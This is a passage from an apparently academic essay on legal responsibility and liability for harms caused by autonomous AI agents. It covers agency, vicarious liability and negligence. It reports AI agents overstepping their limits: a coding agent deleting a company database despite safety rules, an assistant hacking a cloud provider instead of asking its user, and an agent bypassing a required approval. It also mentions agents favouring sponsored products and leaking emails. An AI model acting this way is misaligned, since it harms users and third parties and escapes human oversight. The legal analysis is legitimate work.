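- **Non-Vacuity.** At least one member's share must reach a fixed minimum, so that responsibility isn't spread too thinly to matter.
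- **Completeness.** The shares must add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga then measure how autonomous each AI agent is. An agent's *executive autonomy* is the probability that it does something outside the range its human supervisor would approve. Its *epistemic autonomy* is the fraction of the uncertainty about its beliefs that remains once the supervisor's beliefs are known. This fraction is 0 if the agent's beliefs can be fully determined from the supervisor's and 1 if the supervisor's beliefs provide no information about them.

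Multiplying the two gives *compound autonomy*. In one of their examples, a hospital's diagnostic agent has executive autonomy of 0.30 and epistemic autonomy of 0.85, so its compound autonomy is 0.255. They multiply the two because they assume that each agent mixes two policies, one that follows human wishes and one of its own. The agent's behaviour is hidden from others only to the extent that it follows its own policy and bases that policy on beliefs they can't infer.

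The theorem concerns feedback cycles that contain at least one human and at least one AI agent. In the hospital, the diagnostic agent informs a treatment agent, a physician reviews the treatment agent's recommendation, and the physician's corrections go back to the diagnostic agent. Let |C| be the number of members in the smallest such cycle, and let A be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent that belongs to one. The theorem is that if A is greater than 1 − 1/|C|, no division of responsibility satisfies all four axioms. The proof goes like this:

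1. The cycle produces some type of outcome on which nobody outside it has any effect. By Attributability, everyone outside the cycle has a share of zero.
2. To foresee that outcome, each member of the cycle would have to predict the others, and some of their behaviour is hidden. According to the paper's Lemma 1, the outcome's probability from any member's point of view is therefore at most 1 − A. By the Foreseeability Bound, no member's share can be larger than that.
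3. Together, the members' shares come to at most |C| × (1 − A).
4. By Completeness, the shares must add up to 1. But if A is greater than 1 − 1/|C|, then |C| × (1 − A) is less than 1, which is a contradiction.

Non-Vacuity plays no part in the contradiction. It matters only if one sets the minimum share fairly high.

Tibebu and Shemtaga illustrate the theorem with an invented trading firm that has ten humans (traders and compliance officers) and eight trading agents. The smallest cycle has three members, so the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667.

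| Lowest compound autonomy | Largest possible share per member | Largest possible total | Responsibility left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.621 | 0.379 | 1.137 | None |
| 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.000 | None |
| 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.900 | 10% |
| 0.867 | 0.133 | 0.399 | 60% |

The firm passes narrowly at 0.621, but at 0.700 the three members can together bear at most 90% of the responsibility. The axioms don't allow the remaining 10% to be assigned to anyone.

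Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 random groups and found responsibility left over in exactly the cases the theorem predicts. This was bound to happen because they calculated the leftover with the formula from the proof. They acknowledge that the simulations test only whether the model is internally consistent, not whether it describes any real system.

### Does the proof work?

The arithmetic in the last two steps is correct, but Lemma 1 is doubtful. Its proof relies on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that because a member's knowledge carries little information about the outcome, the outcome must be improbable from that member's point of view. This doesn't follow. Suppose the trading agents lose money on 90% of days, with no detectable pattern. Nothing a trader knows helps her predict whether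 today will be a bad day, but she can still correctly put the chance of a loss at 90%. If the agents were fully autonomous, Lemma 1 would require her to put it at zero.

The paper's appendix contains a more sensible limit, under which the probability can be as high as the outcome's base rate (how often it happens anyway) plus a term for what the member knows. The appendix then gives the lemma's limit, which omits the base rate, with no explanation for the omission.

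Putting the base rate back creates a different problem, because many serious accidents are rare. Suppose that three members each see a 1% chance of an accident, and it happens. Under the Foreseeability Bound, their shares can add up to at most 3%, but Completeness requires 100%. Autonomy doesn't cause this contradiction, since the same one would arise if the three members were human engineers and the accident was a collapsed bridge.

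Tibebu and Shemtaga claim the opposite, that below the threshold an acceptable division always exists. But their proof assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, and in the rare accident they add up to 0.03. They defend the assumption with a legal test of causation, under which a cause is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. That test helps a court decide what caused an accident after it has happened, but it implies nothing about how likely the accident looked beforehand.

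The problem is the Foreseeability Bound, which is much stricter than ordinary foreseeability. A driver who speeds past a school may have only a one in 10,000 chance of hitting a child. If he does hit one, nobody would say that he bears at most 0.01% of the responsibility. We ask whether he should have recognised the danger and slowed down. Tibebu and Shemtaga base the axiom on the principle that "ought implies can", but that principle supports asking whether he could have avoided the accident, and gives no reason to cap his responsibility at the accident's probability.

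The first step of the proof is also flawed. To show that outsiders have no effect, the appendix argues that changing an outsider's action leaves the rules followed by the cycle's members unchanged. That is true, but it can change the inputs to those rules. If a compliance officer outside the cycle halves the agents' trading limit, the agents respond to limits as before but trade less. This matters for accountability because the people who set permissions and decide to deploy agents will often be outside the cycle. The theorem assigns them no responsibility, though after Königs's argument they are the first candidates one would consider.

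### A chain with no human in it

Even if the proof were sound, it would not apply to the purchasing workflow, which runs one way from the first agent to the last and has no cycle containing a human. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that such one-way arrangements are always governable, however autonomous the agents are.

If the manager starts correcting the fourth agent's orders and the agent adapts to her corrections, they form a two-member cycle, for which the threshold is only 0.5. Adding a human who corrects the agents' work could therefore make a governable workflow ungovernable, which is a strange result for anyone who wants a person to answer for the outcome.

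The problem arises partly because the model lets AI agents hold shares of responsibility. In the one-way chain, the five agents could hold all of it. The trading firm has a similar problem even when it satisfies all four axioms. If two of the three members in its smallest cycle are AI agents, the human can bear at most 37.9% of the responsibility, and at least 62.1% belongs to software that nobody can usefully punish. Satisfying the axioms therefore doesn't guarantee a meaningful accountable party.

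The model also divides responsibility only among individual members, so the company as a whole gets no share. Tibebu and Shemtaga recognise that this is a choice. They say the impossibility would disappear if it were enough for the group to have caused the outcome together. They leave a method for assigning responsibility to groups to a later paper.

They say that transparency and audits cannot remove the impossibility as long as autonomy stays the same. But in their model, anything that makes an agent's beliefs easier to infer lowers its epistemic autonomy by definition. A company above the threshold could therefore get below it by making its agents more predictable, which would be sensible even without the theorem.

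### The trilemma

Tibebu and Shemtaga draw a trilemma from the theorem. An organisation cannot combine agents above the autonomy threshold, responsibility only for those who caused the outcome and could foresee it, and responsibility that is fully assigned with at least one substantial share. The threshold is hard to defend, but an organisation does face this choice whenever nobody who caused a harm could have foreseen it. It can then restrict its agents, leave some of the responsibility unassigned, or assign it to somebody who doesn't meet the usual conditions.

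Companies will be tempted to take the last option by naming one human overseer. If nothing the overseer did affected the outcome, naming her satisfies Completeness only by dropping the requirements of causal contribution and foreseeability. The purchasing manager is in this position if her company puts her name on payments she could not see or stop.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens defend something similar for military robots. Under what they call "blank check" responsibility, a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. This is easier to defend for a general who can refuse to send the robots out than for a manager whose employer has already switched the agents on.

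The law sometimes relaxes the same conditions deliberately. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for harm even if nobody shows it was careless, and under vicarious liability it may have to pay for a wrong someone else committed.

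## Holding a company liable for its agents' acts as if they were employees

Under vicarious liability, if a purchasing clerk harms somebody while doing his job, his employer may owe the victim compensation even if it chose him carefully, trained him and told him not to do what he did. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, victims would not have to prove that anyone in charge was careless, and companies could not excuse themselves by arguing that their agents are unpredictable, since human employees are unpredictable too.

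### From a clerk's wrong to the employer's bill

English courts go through three steps, and other common-law countries use similar ones.

1. **A relationship.** The wrongdoer must be an employee or in a position much like an employee's. A business isn't normally liable for an independent contractor, such as a haulage firm it hires for one delivery.
2. **A wrong by the other person.** The employee must have committed a tort, which is a civil wrong such as negligence or defamation.
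3. **A link to the job.** The tort must be closely connected with what the employer authorised the employee to do.

Two cases against the supermarket chain Morrisons show how the third step works. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court held the chain liable for a petrol station attendant who attacked a customer, because the attack grew out of his serving the man and ordering him off the premises. In 2020 the court held that Morrisons was not liable for an employee who published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. He had access to the data through his job, but he published it to pursue a grudge against the company.

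Suppose the purchasing company employs human clerks, and one of them carelessly assures an honest stationery firm that it has won a year's contract. The firm turns away other work, but the contract goes to the fraudster. The company would probably have to pay, because the clerk is an employee, negotiating was his job, and he has arguably committed the tort of negligent misstatement.

If the company's third AI agent sends the same email, the link to the job is just as close, but the other two steps fail. The company has licensed software, not employed a person. A court could perhaps stretch the idea of employment to cover this, but the software still can't be negligent because it owes no duty of care. Vicarious liability transfers one person's liability to another, so it can't apply when the agent has no liability to transfer.

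### What the UK taskforce concluded

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) took the same view in its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs the taskforce, which has government support and aims to clarify how English law applies to new technology (Fountain Court, 2026). It consulted on a draft in early 2026 and published the final statement, which covers unintended harm, on 7 July. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

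A party can be vicariously liable only for a legal person who is itself liable, and an AI tool is not a legal person. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the taskforce therefore ruled out vicarious liability for the tool's acts, but said an employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI negligently.

To make the company vicariously liable, the stationery firm has to find an employee who did something wrong, and the purchasing manager's name is on the approvals. The firm's lawyers would have to argue that she should have caught an error she had 0.9 seconds to notice. She would become a moral crumple zone, blamed so that the firm could recover money from her employer. The firm could instead sue the company for its own carelessness in deploying the agents, but would then have to prove it.

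The final statement adds another possibility, which doesn't require an employee to be at fault. Some duties are non-delegable, which means a party that owes one remains liable even if it gets someone else to do the work. Examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. If an AI system causes the kind of harm that the hospital had a duty to prevent, the hospital will probably be liable even if it was not negligent in using the system.

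Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), lawyers at Shoosmiths, describe the taskforce's example of a National Health Service trust that buys a diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, though it can ask the developer to contribute to the compensation.

A non-delegable duty would make a hospital with a fully agentic diagnostic workflow liable for the tool much as it is for its own staff. The stationery firm would not have such a duty, because these duties are rare and tend to arise in places such as schools, prisons and care homes. Even a hospital may not be liable if the tool makes a mistake although its developer took every reasonable precaution. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin summarise the leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), as making the party with the duty liable for a contractor's negligence, and here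 there may have been none.

### Authority to act for someone else

Agency law uses the word "agent" differently from the software field. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) takes its definition of agency from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law. Agency is a relationship in which two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. Much of agency law determines when the agent's dealings bind the principal.

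| Rule | What it requires | With a human clerk | With the purchasing agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done | The company told him to buy only from approved suppliers | The company can set a limit, but software has no belief for a court to assess |
| Apparent authority | The principal's own conduct gives an outsider good reason to think the agent has authority | The company gave him a job title and paid for his earlier orders | The company connected the agents to its ordering account and paid for their earlier orders |
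| Ratification | The principal accepts the act afterwards, knowing the important facts | The manager learns that he overspent and keeps the goods | The manager approves the order without reading it |
| Sub-agency | An agent appoints another and answers to the principal for what that one does | He brings in a broker and answers for the broker's work | One AI agent passes a task to the next but can't answer for it |

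Apparent authority carries over best, because it depends on what the company did and what the outsider believed. If the agents order 400 boxes of toner instead of four, an honest supplier who has filled their orders for months can reasonably expect payment. The fraudulent supplier can't use this argument, because it knew the company would never have agreed to the deal. The company can refuse to pay it anything more, but may never recover the money the agents have already sent.

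Ratification depends on knowledge, so it works badly when a manager approves an agent's orders without examining them. A court might still decide that she took the risk of not knowing, particularly if she had reason to look more closely. The company would then be bound by an order that nobody there had understood.

Something similar has already happened to an individual. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* story about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had given the agent no actual authority to buy a sponsorship. Whether it had apparent authority would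 depend on what he had led the other side to believe.

The Restatement's commentary says that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it. This makes contracts simpler, because an order sent by the company's software is the company's order, just as a letter from its printer would be the company's letter. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. But many torts depend on carelessness, knowledge or intent, which an instrument does not have.

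### More than one principal

A human clerk normally works for one employer, while several companies may shape what an AI agent does. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, points out that the user can't see or change most of what those companies have built in. It also argues that AI agents can't fulfil an agent's legal duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. It cites research on 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents when their instructions encouraged it. In another study, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than their owner made a request sound urgent.

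In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) calls developers "shadow principals" because they have persistent, partly hidden influence over an agent that supposedly acts for its user. Lee thinks agency law has no good way to deal with them, but would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

In the purchasing example, the vendor might have built the second agent to favour suppliers who pay the vendor a commission. A clerk who secretly took such commissions would have to hand them over to his employer, but the software has no money, so the company would need a claim against the vendor. The risk of such bias is a good reason for a company not to trust its agents as it would a loyal employee. It is a weaker reason to excuse the company from liability to outsiders, because an honest supplier can hold an employer to an order that a disloyal clerk placed with apparent authority.

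### Proposals to change the rules

In *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, Huberman (2021) proposes extending vicarious liability to whoever deploys an autonomous machine. He would treat such machines as "pure legal agents", which can act for someone in law without being legal persons. Deployment would take the place of employment, and the deployer would be liable for wrongful harm the machine caused in the course of deployment. His reason is that negligence law leaves the loss with a blameless victim when nobody can trace the harm to a careless human.

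He also rejects a comparison with wild animals and explosives, for which people are strictly liable, because autonomous machines may be safer than the humans they replace. His version would still require the machine to do something that would count as a tort. The company would be liable for the email to the stationery firm only if a careful clerk would not have sent it. Huberman had physical machines such as cars and surgical robots in mind, but this test seems just as usable in an office.

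Many rules make liability depend on what someone intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) warn that a business might escape these rules by giving the work to AI, which in their view does not have intentions the way humans do. They regard AI programs as risky agents that act on behalf of people, and would apply objective standards to them. A court could presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its conduct, or could require reasonable care. In practice, these standards would bind the people and organisations that design, deploy and use the AI.

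The difference would matter if the third agent lied to a supplier about a rival's price. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that, in the taskforce's view, a chatbot's false statement could amount to deceit only if the developer or user meant someone to believe it and either meant it to be false or was reckless about its truth. If nobody at the company expected the agent to lie, the supplier would have no claim in deceit, even if the lie helped the company. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the supplier would have a claim, but the company would be liable for deception that no human intended.

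Kolt finds agency law more useful for describing the problem than for solving it. A principal may know less than the agent, may give it too much discretion, and may be unable to rely on its loyalty. Employers deal with this by rewarding good work, monitoring employees and penalising misconduct. Kolt doubts that these methods will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale, so he calls for new technical and legal infrastructure. This also weakens the analogy with employment, since the purchasing company can't discipline its agents as it would a clerk.

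### When an AI agent goes off on its own

Yao tries to fit AI agents into categories that courts already use. An employer remains liable for an employee who deviates slightly from his duties (a "detour"), but not for one who abandons them for his own purposes (a "frolic"). Yao would treat an AI agent that replaces its user's goal with another as on a frolic. The user would then not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

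To decide whether this has happened, a court would check the agent's log to see whether a human set an overall goal, whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it was a high-risk step that needed confirmation. If the chain connects the goal to the step but nobody authorised the step, the agent has only chosen a bad way to pursue the goal. Yao then applies the test that separates employees from independent contractors, which depends on who controlled how the work was done.

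The payment to the fraudulent supplier belongs in this last group because the agents were still buying supplies, though badly. Oddly, the less the company supervises its agents, the more they resemble independent contractors, for whom a client is generally not liable. But a client can usually be excused because the victim can sue the contractor instead, which isn't possible with the purchasing agents.

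Yao partly avoids this result. A deployer can be liable if it gave the agent dangerous powers without spending caps or confirmation steps, and a user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to pay can share the fault. The purchasing company is both user and deployer, so it would probably be liable. But the court would then be examining how the company set up the workflow, and the comparison with contractors would add little.

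The frolic rule has a similar weakness. An employer is not liable for a frolic because the employee was pursuing his own ends, like the Morrisons employee with his grudge. An AI agent that drifts from its goal has no private interests. The drift is a failure of the system the company chose to run, and releasing the company when the failure is worst gives it less reason to watch for one. The supplier would also have to rely on a claim against the developer for a defective product. Freshfields notes that in England such claims are likely to succeed only in narrow circumstances, mainly where the AI is part of a physical product.

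### Whose act, and whose knowledge?

Courts have mostly avoided these theories by finding a person or company whose own conduct they could judge. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him he could claim the discount after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

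In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded the customer about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision is final, but it concerned a small claim and does not bind other courts. The UK taskforce reaches a similar conclusion. Slaughter and May explain that a business could be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking for it, or represents that the chatbot's statements are true.

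Some rules also depend on what a party knew. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in April 2017 caused trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2, whose program had profited, sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were a mistake and that B2C2 must have known it. Because programs can't know anything, Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what the programmer of B2C2's software had known or believed from when he wrote it until the trades took place. He had not known that the trades would result from a mistake, and B2C2 won by a majority in February 2020.

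This was a final ruling from the country's highest court, but the programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. An agent that runs on a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. The purchasing workflow also has no single programmer. The model developer's engineers, the vendor's engineers and the manager each know something about the agents, but perhaps none of them has thought about the fraudulent supplier.

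In *Mobley v Workday*, the alleged agent under agency law is a company, not its software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected each time. He alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated screening applicants to Workday, which could make it their agent under anti-discrimination law. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

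The case shows that a software vendor may be held liable for work its customers delegate to it, which could matter for the vendor of the purchasing agents. But the case rests on statutes that apply to an employer's agents as well as to the employer, and most of the law that protects suppliers has no such provision.

### Autonomy as an excuse

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, addresses the kind of argument Air Canada made. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or say that somebody else was at fault. The purchasing company could not avoid liability by arguing that its agents had acted autonomously, but the stationery firm would still have to prove every part of an ordinary claim.

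Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was asked at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. He rejected the idea that agents "break loose" or have "wills and desires of their own", according to the transcript in WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026). He said audit trails in many such cases showed that the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and said that the man who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

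The comparison works when somebody gave the instruction, but in some cases nobody did. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company. In April 2026 the agent ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database and the backups in about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, which it broke. But it stayed within the access it had, and the cloud platform did not require a second confirmation. Access is a better basis than instructions for holding somebody responsible here. It also fits the purchasing company, where somebody connected the agents to the bank account, although nobody told them to pay a fraudster.

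Ferguson's remarks are not a rule or a decision, though an FTC spokesperson has since confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (SecurityWeek, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). Other laws may not reach as far as Ferguson suggests. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, who warned that the main federal hacking statute requires a person to gain access intentionally. That requirement is hard to apply to someone whose agent broke into a system without being asked.

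### A payer who may have nothing to explain

Attributing an agent's acts to a company can reliably establish who must pay, especially where a contract or a statement to a customer is at issue, but the company may pay without explaining anything. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal could still decide the case. When an employer is vicariously liable for a clerk's act, both the employer and the court can at least ask the clerk why he did it.

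Liability gives the company a reason to prevent harm, but paying compensation may cost less than prevention. Suppose each of the two bad orders a day costs $500 in compensation, and each of the 12 or 13 people needed to check every order costs $250 a day. Checking would cost at least $3,000 a day to avoid $1,000 in compensation, so a company that cared only about cost would leave the orders unchecked. It might still limit first payments to new suppliers, which costs very little. The company therefore has the power to prevent some of the harm, but it would have that power without any doctrine of attribution.

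Treating the agents as employees would not change the manager's own liability, because vicarious liability falls on the employer and not on an employee's supervisor. Even with five human clerks, she would have been liable for their wrongs only if she had done something wrong herself. But she could have supervised the clerks. Whether she or anyone above her should have arranged something equivalent for the agents is a question about those people's own conduct, and a court would have to judge it on that basis.

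## Liability for careless deployment and for defective AI

The law of negligence judges people and companies by their own conduct, so a claimant doesn't have to treat software as an employee or find a human clerk who made a mistake. She can argue that the company was careless when it handed its purchasing to agents, or in how it ran them afterwards. In the earlier example, the third agent wrongly assured an honest stationery firm that it had won a contract, and the firm turned away other work. To recover its loss from the company in negligence, the firm has to prove four things:

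1. **Duty.** The company owed the firm a duty to take care.
2. **Breach.** The company did less than a reasonable company would have done.
3. **Causation.** The firm would not have suffered the loss if the company had taken care.
4. **Remoteness.** The loss was of a type that a reasonable person could have foreseen.

### Who is owed care

In Singapore, according to IMDA's discussion paper, a duty of care depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, how close the relationship between the parties was, and whether there are policy reasons against a duty. English courts consider much the same things. They are also reluctant to compensate purely financial loss, meaning loss not caused by injury or damaged property. The main exception is when the defendant took responsibility for what it told the claimant. The stationery firm therefore has a reasonable case, because it relied on an email sent in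 the company's name, but a supplier that the agents overlooked probably has no case.

A duty is harder to establish against the companies that made the AI. According to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement, as summarised in A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the developer of a tool that reads medical scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee. This leaves the purchasing company and its vendor in what A&O Shearman call the "squeezed middle". They may have to pay for harm, and the model developer's contract may prevent them from recovering the money.

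### What counts as carelessness

No human at the company wrote the email to the stationery firm, so the firm has to look for carelessness in earlier decisions. One is which tasks to give the agents, since letting them reorder toner from a supplier the company has used for years is much safer than letting them decide which strangers to trust. Another is which permissions to give them. IMDA's lawyers list over-broad permissions and missing approval thresholds among the errors an operator can make, and the purchasing company gave its agents access to its bank account with no limit on first payments. A third is how much autonomy to allow, and some of the lawyers thought that whoever grants more of it accepts more of the risk.

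After that, the company may not look for problems. Arguing later that it knew of none would be a weak defence, because a court asks what a reasonable company ought to have anticipated. The company still has an incentive to stay ignorant, since an audit that finds a warning sign makes later harm harder to excuse. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) argues that foreseeing harmful AI behaviour depends largely on due diligence by the AI's creators, who similarly have little incentive to do it currently.

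A company that failed to check its AI's work can also lose out when it is the victim, because if it sues its vendor over the fraudulent payment, a court can reduce its compensation for contributory negligence. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes one of the taskforce's examples, a user who fails to intervene when errors first emerge.

### Can switching off review be the breach?

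The taskforce thinks that professionals such as doctors and lawyers are likely to be negligent if they fail to oversee an AI system's outputs, but that they may also sometimes be negligent for not using AI. The law requires reasonable precautions, and a human check is only one kind. A company that replaced human approvals with a classifier that catches dangerous commands far more often, as Anthropic's did in its test, would have a good defence, but a company that switched off review without replacing it would not.

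Cost matters too. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which it is careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. English courts weigh similar factors without the formula. In the earlier calculation, checking every order cost at least $3,000 a day and prevented $1,000 in losses. By this test, the company isn't careless merely because it leaves most orders unchecked.

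Suppose 20 of the day's 2,000 orders are first payments to new suppliers, and one of the two bad orders is usually among them. Checking those 20 at three minutes each takes an hour, which costs about $31 at the same wage and usually prevents a $500 loss, so switching off that check would be careless. IMDA's lawyers similarly suggest monitoring for routine tasks and human authorisation for significant decisions.

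The company gains little by having the manager click "approve" 2,000 times instead, because a court can ask what her review could have achieved in the time available.

### Alice's assistant

IMDA's lawyers also applied negligence law to a hypothetical case in which everyone may have been careful. Company Y provides an AI personal assistant that can operate a computer. Y warns users in its terms that the agent may do unexpected things and that they remain responsible for them. Alice gives the agent access to a document, stored with cloud provider Z, that contains her phone number and card details. With every task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

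Alice asks the agent to book a popular class that opens for registration at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get her details. The hack costs Z money and causes further downtime. It also makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers have their identities stolen. The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered the hack a high-impact action and would normally have asked Alice first, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

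| Actor | What reasonable care might require | Why the actor may not be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts; disclose known weaknesses | Safeguards on general-purpose agents still have limits |
| Tooling provider | Perhaps block some harmful actions | Its browser tool worked correctly |
| Company Y | Test the agent, give users ways to oversee it and disclose remaining risks | It may have done all this, and it warned users |
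| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first; monitor it | She told it every time, and she can't watch it constantly |
| Cloud provider Z | Secure its servers, perhaps against agents in particular | It met the industry standard |

Even if Company Y was careless, it may not have owed Z a duty. Z was not its customer, and a duty to anyone an agent might hack would come close to a duty to the whole world. Some of the lawyers replied that companies intend these products for use at scale, and that people already expect companies to fix security flaws.

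### Foreseeing the risk, the type and the manner

Foreseeability is the harder problem in Alice's case. IMDA's paper distinguishes three things a person might foresee. The *risk* of harm (that the agent might hurt somebody) affects whether there is a duty. The *type* of harm, such as financial loss or physical injury, limits what the victim can recover. The *manner* in which the harm occurs generally doesn't matter.

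The paper cites *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) for the last point. Workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children might play, so the defendant was liable. The paper applies the same reasoning to a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company running it may not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen that the agent would lose people money.

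Whether the harm was foreseeable then depends largely on how broadly a court describes the type of harm. "Financial loss" is easy to foresee from an agent with somebody's card details, but "loss from a cyberattack on a cloud provider" is much harder to foresee from an assistant that books classes. According to the paper, the hack was arguably an abnormal escalation.

Some of the lawyers replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses one has foreseen that something unexpected will happen. In one real example, a company's coding agent needed approval for a change from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone, and it found a way to release the change without him.

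Taken literally, the reply goes too far, because "agents do strange things" identifies no type of harm and would make people liable for almost anything. A narrower version is more convincing. Once people know that agents sometimes get round an approval step when the approver is away, a developer can't treat the next such case as a surprise just because the details are new. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) makes a related argument about personal injury in American law, where developers may claim that harm was unforeseeable because it came about in a novel or obscure way. Abungu thinks that accepting this claim would put responsibility in the wrong place.

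What is foreseeable also changes over time. IMDA published the hypothetical in May 2026, and two months later OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. A developer whose agent did the same today would find it much harder to argue that the hack was unforeseeable.

The purchasing company has a weaker excuse than anyone in Alice's case, because fraud and giving a supplier wrong information are ordinary risks of buying things. An AI agent made the mistake instead of a clerk, but that changes only how it happened.

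### Did the agent's own choice cause the harm?

A defendant may also argue that the agent's decision, rather than the defendant's own carelessness, caused the loss. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) describes the taskforce's comparison of autonomous AI to a child. If an adult carelessly leaves a child with matches, the child's decision to light one usually does not relieve the adult of liability, even if the child did it deliberately. Similarly, the taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm caused by AI acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

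The statement is less definite about very autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, and accepts that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable without developing the law further. As autonomy increases, it becomes easier to foresee that something will go wrong but harder to prove what went wrong. The Law Gazette reports that the statement warns of possible "liability gaps" where claimants can't prove causation.

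Courts can sometimes help claimants who lack proof. If the company failed to keep records, a judge may draw inferences in the claimant's favour. In *Fairchild* (2002), workers had developed cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and they could not prove whose asbestos had caused it. The court instead accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. But English courts have not applied this approach outside personal injury, so it would not help the stationery firm at present.

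Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that such problems call for targeted changes to tort law rather than a new system. He compares them to medical malpractice, where courts have found ways to decide cases even though nobody can be sure that the patient would have recovered with better treatment. AI cases should be easier in one respect, because an expert can run the agents again with a payment limit in place, while a doctor can't treat the same patient twice. The taskforce suggests simulations of this kind. If the agents paid the fraudster in 80 of 100 runs without the limit and in 5 of 100 with it, a court could reasonably conclude that the missing limit caused the loss. This works only if somebody has kept the same model and its inputs, which depends on the company's records.

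Herbosch's argument is strongest for cases like this, where somebody was careless and the difficulty is proving it. It is weaker for Alice's case, because if everyone took reasonable care, better evidence would only confirm that, and Z and its customers would bear their own losses under negligence law.

### Reservoirs, tigers and dogs

Strict liability would move the loss to somebody else without proof of carelessness. Common-law courts already impose it for some dangerous things. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water burst from a reservoir and flooded a neighbouring mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay although he had not been negligent. Some of IMDA's lawyers thought that an agent's unexpected behaviour was like such an escape, while others were wary of calling agents dangerous. The rule would be of limited use anyway, because English courts confine it to harm to interests in land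 and still require the type of damage to be foreseeable.

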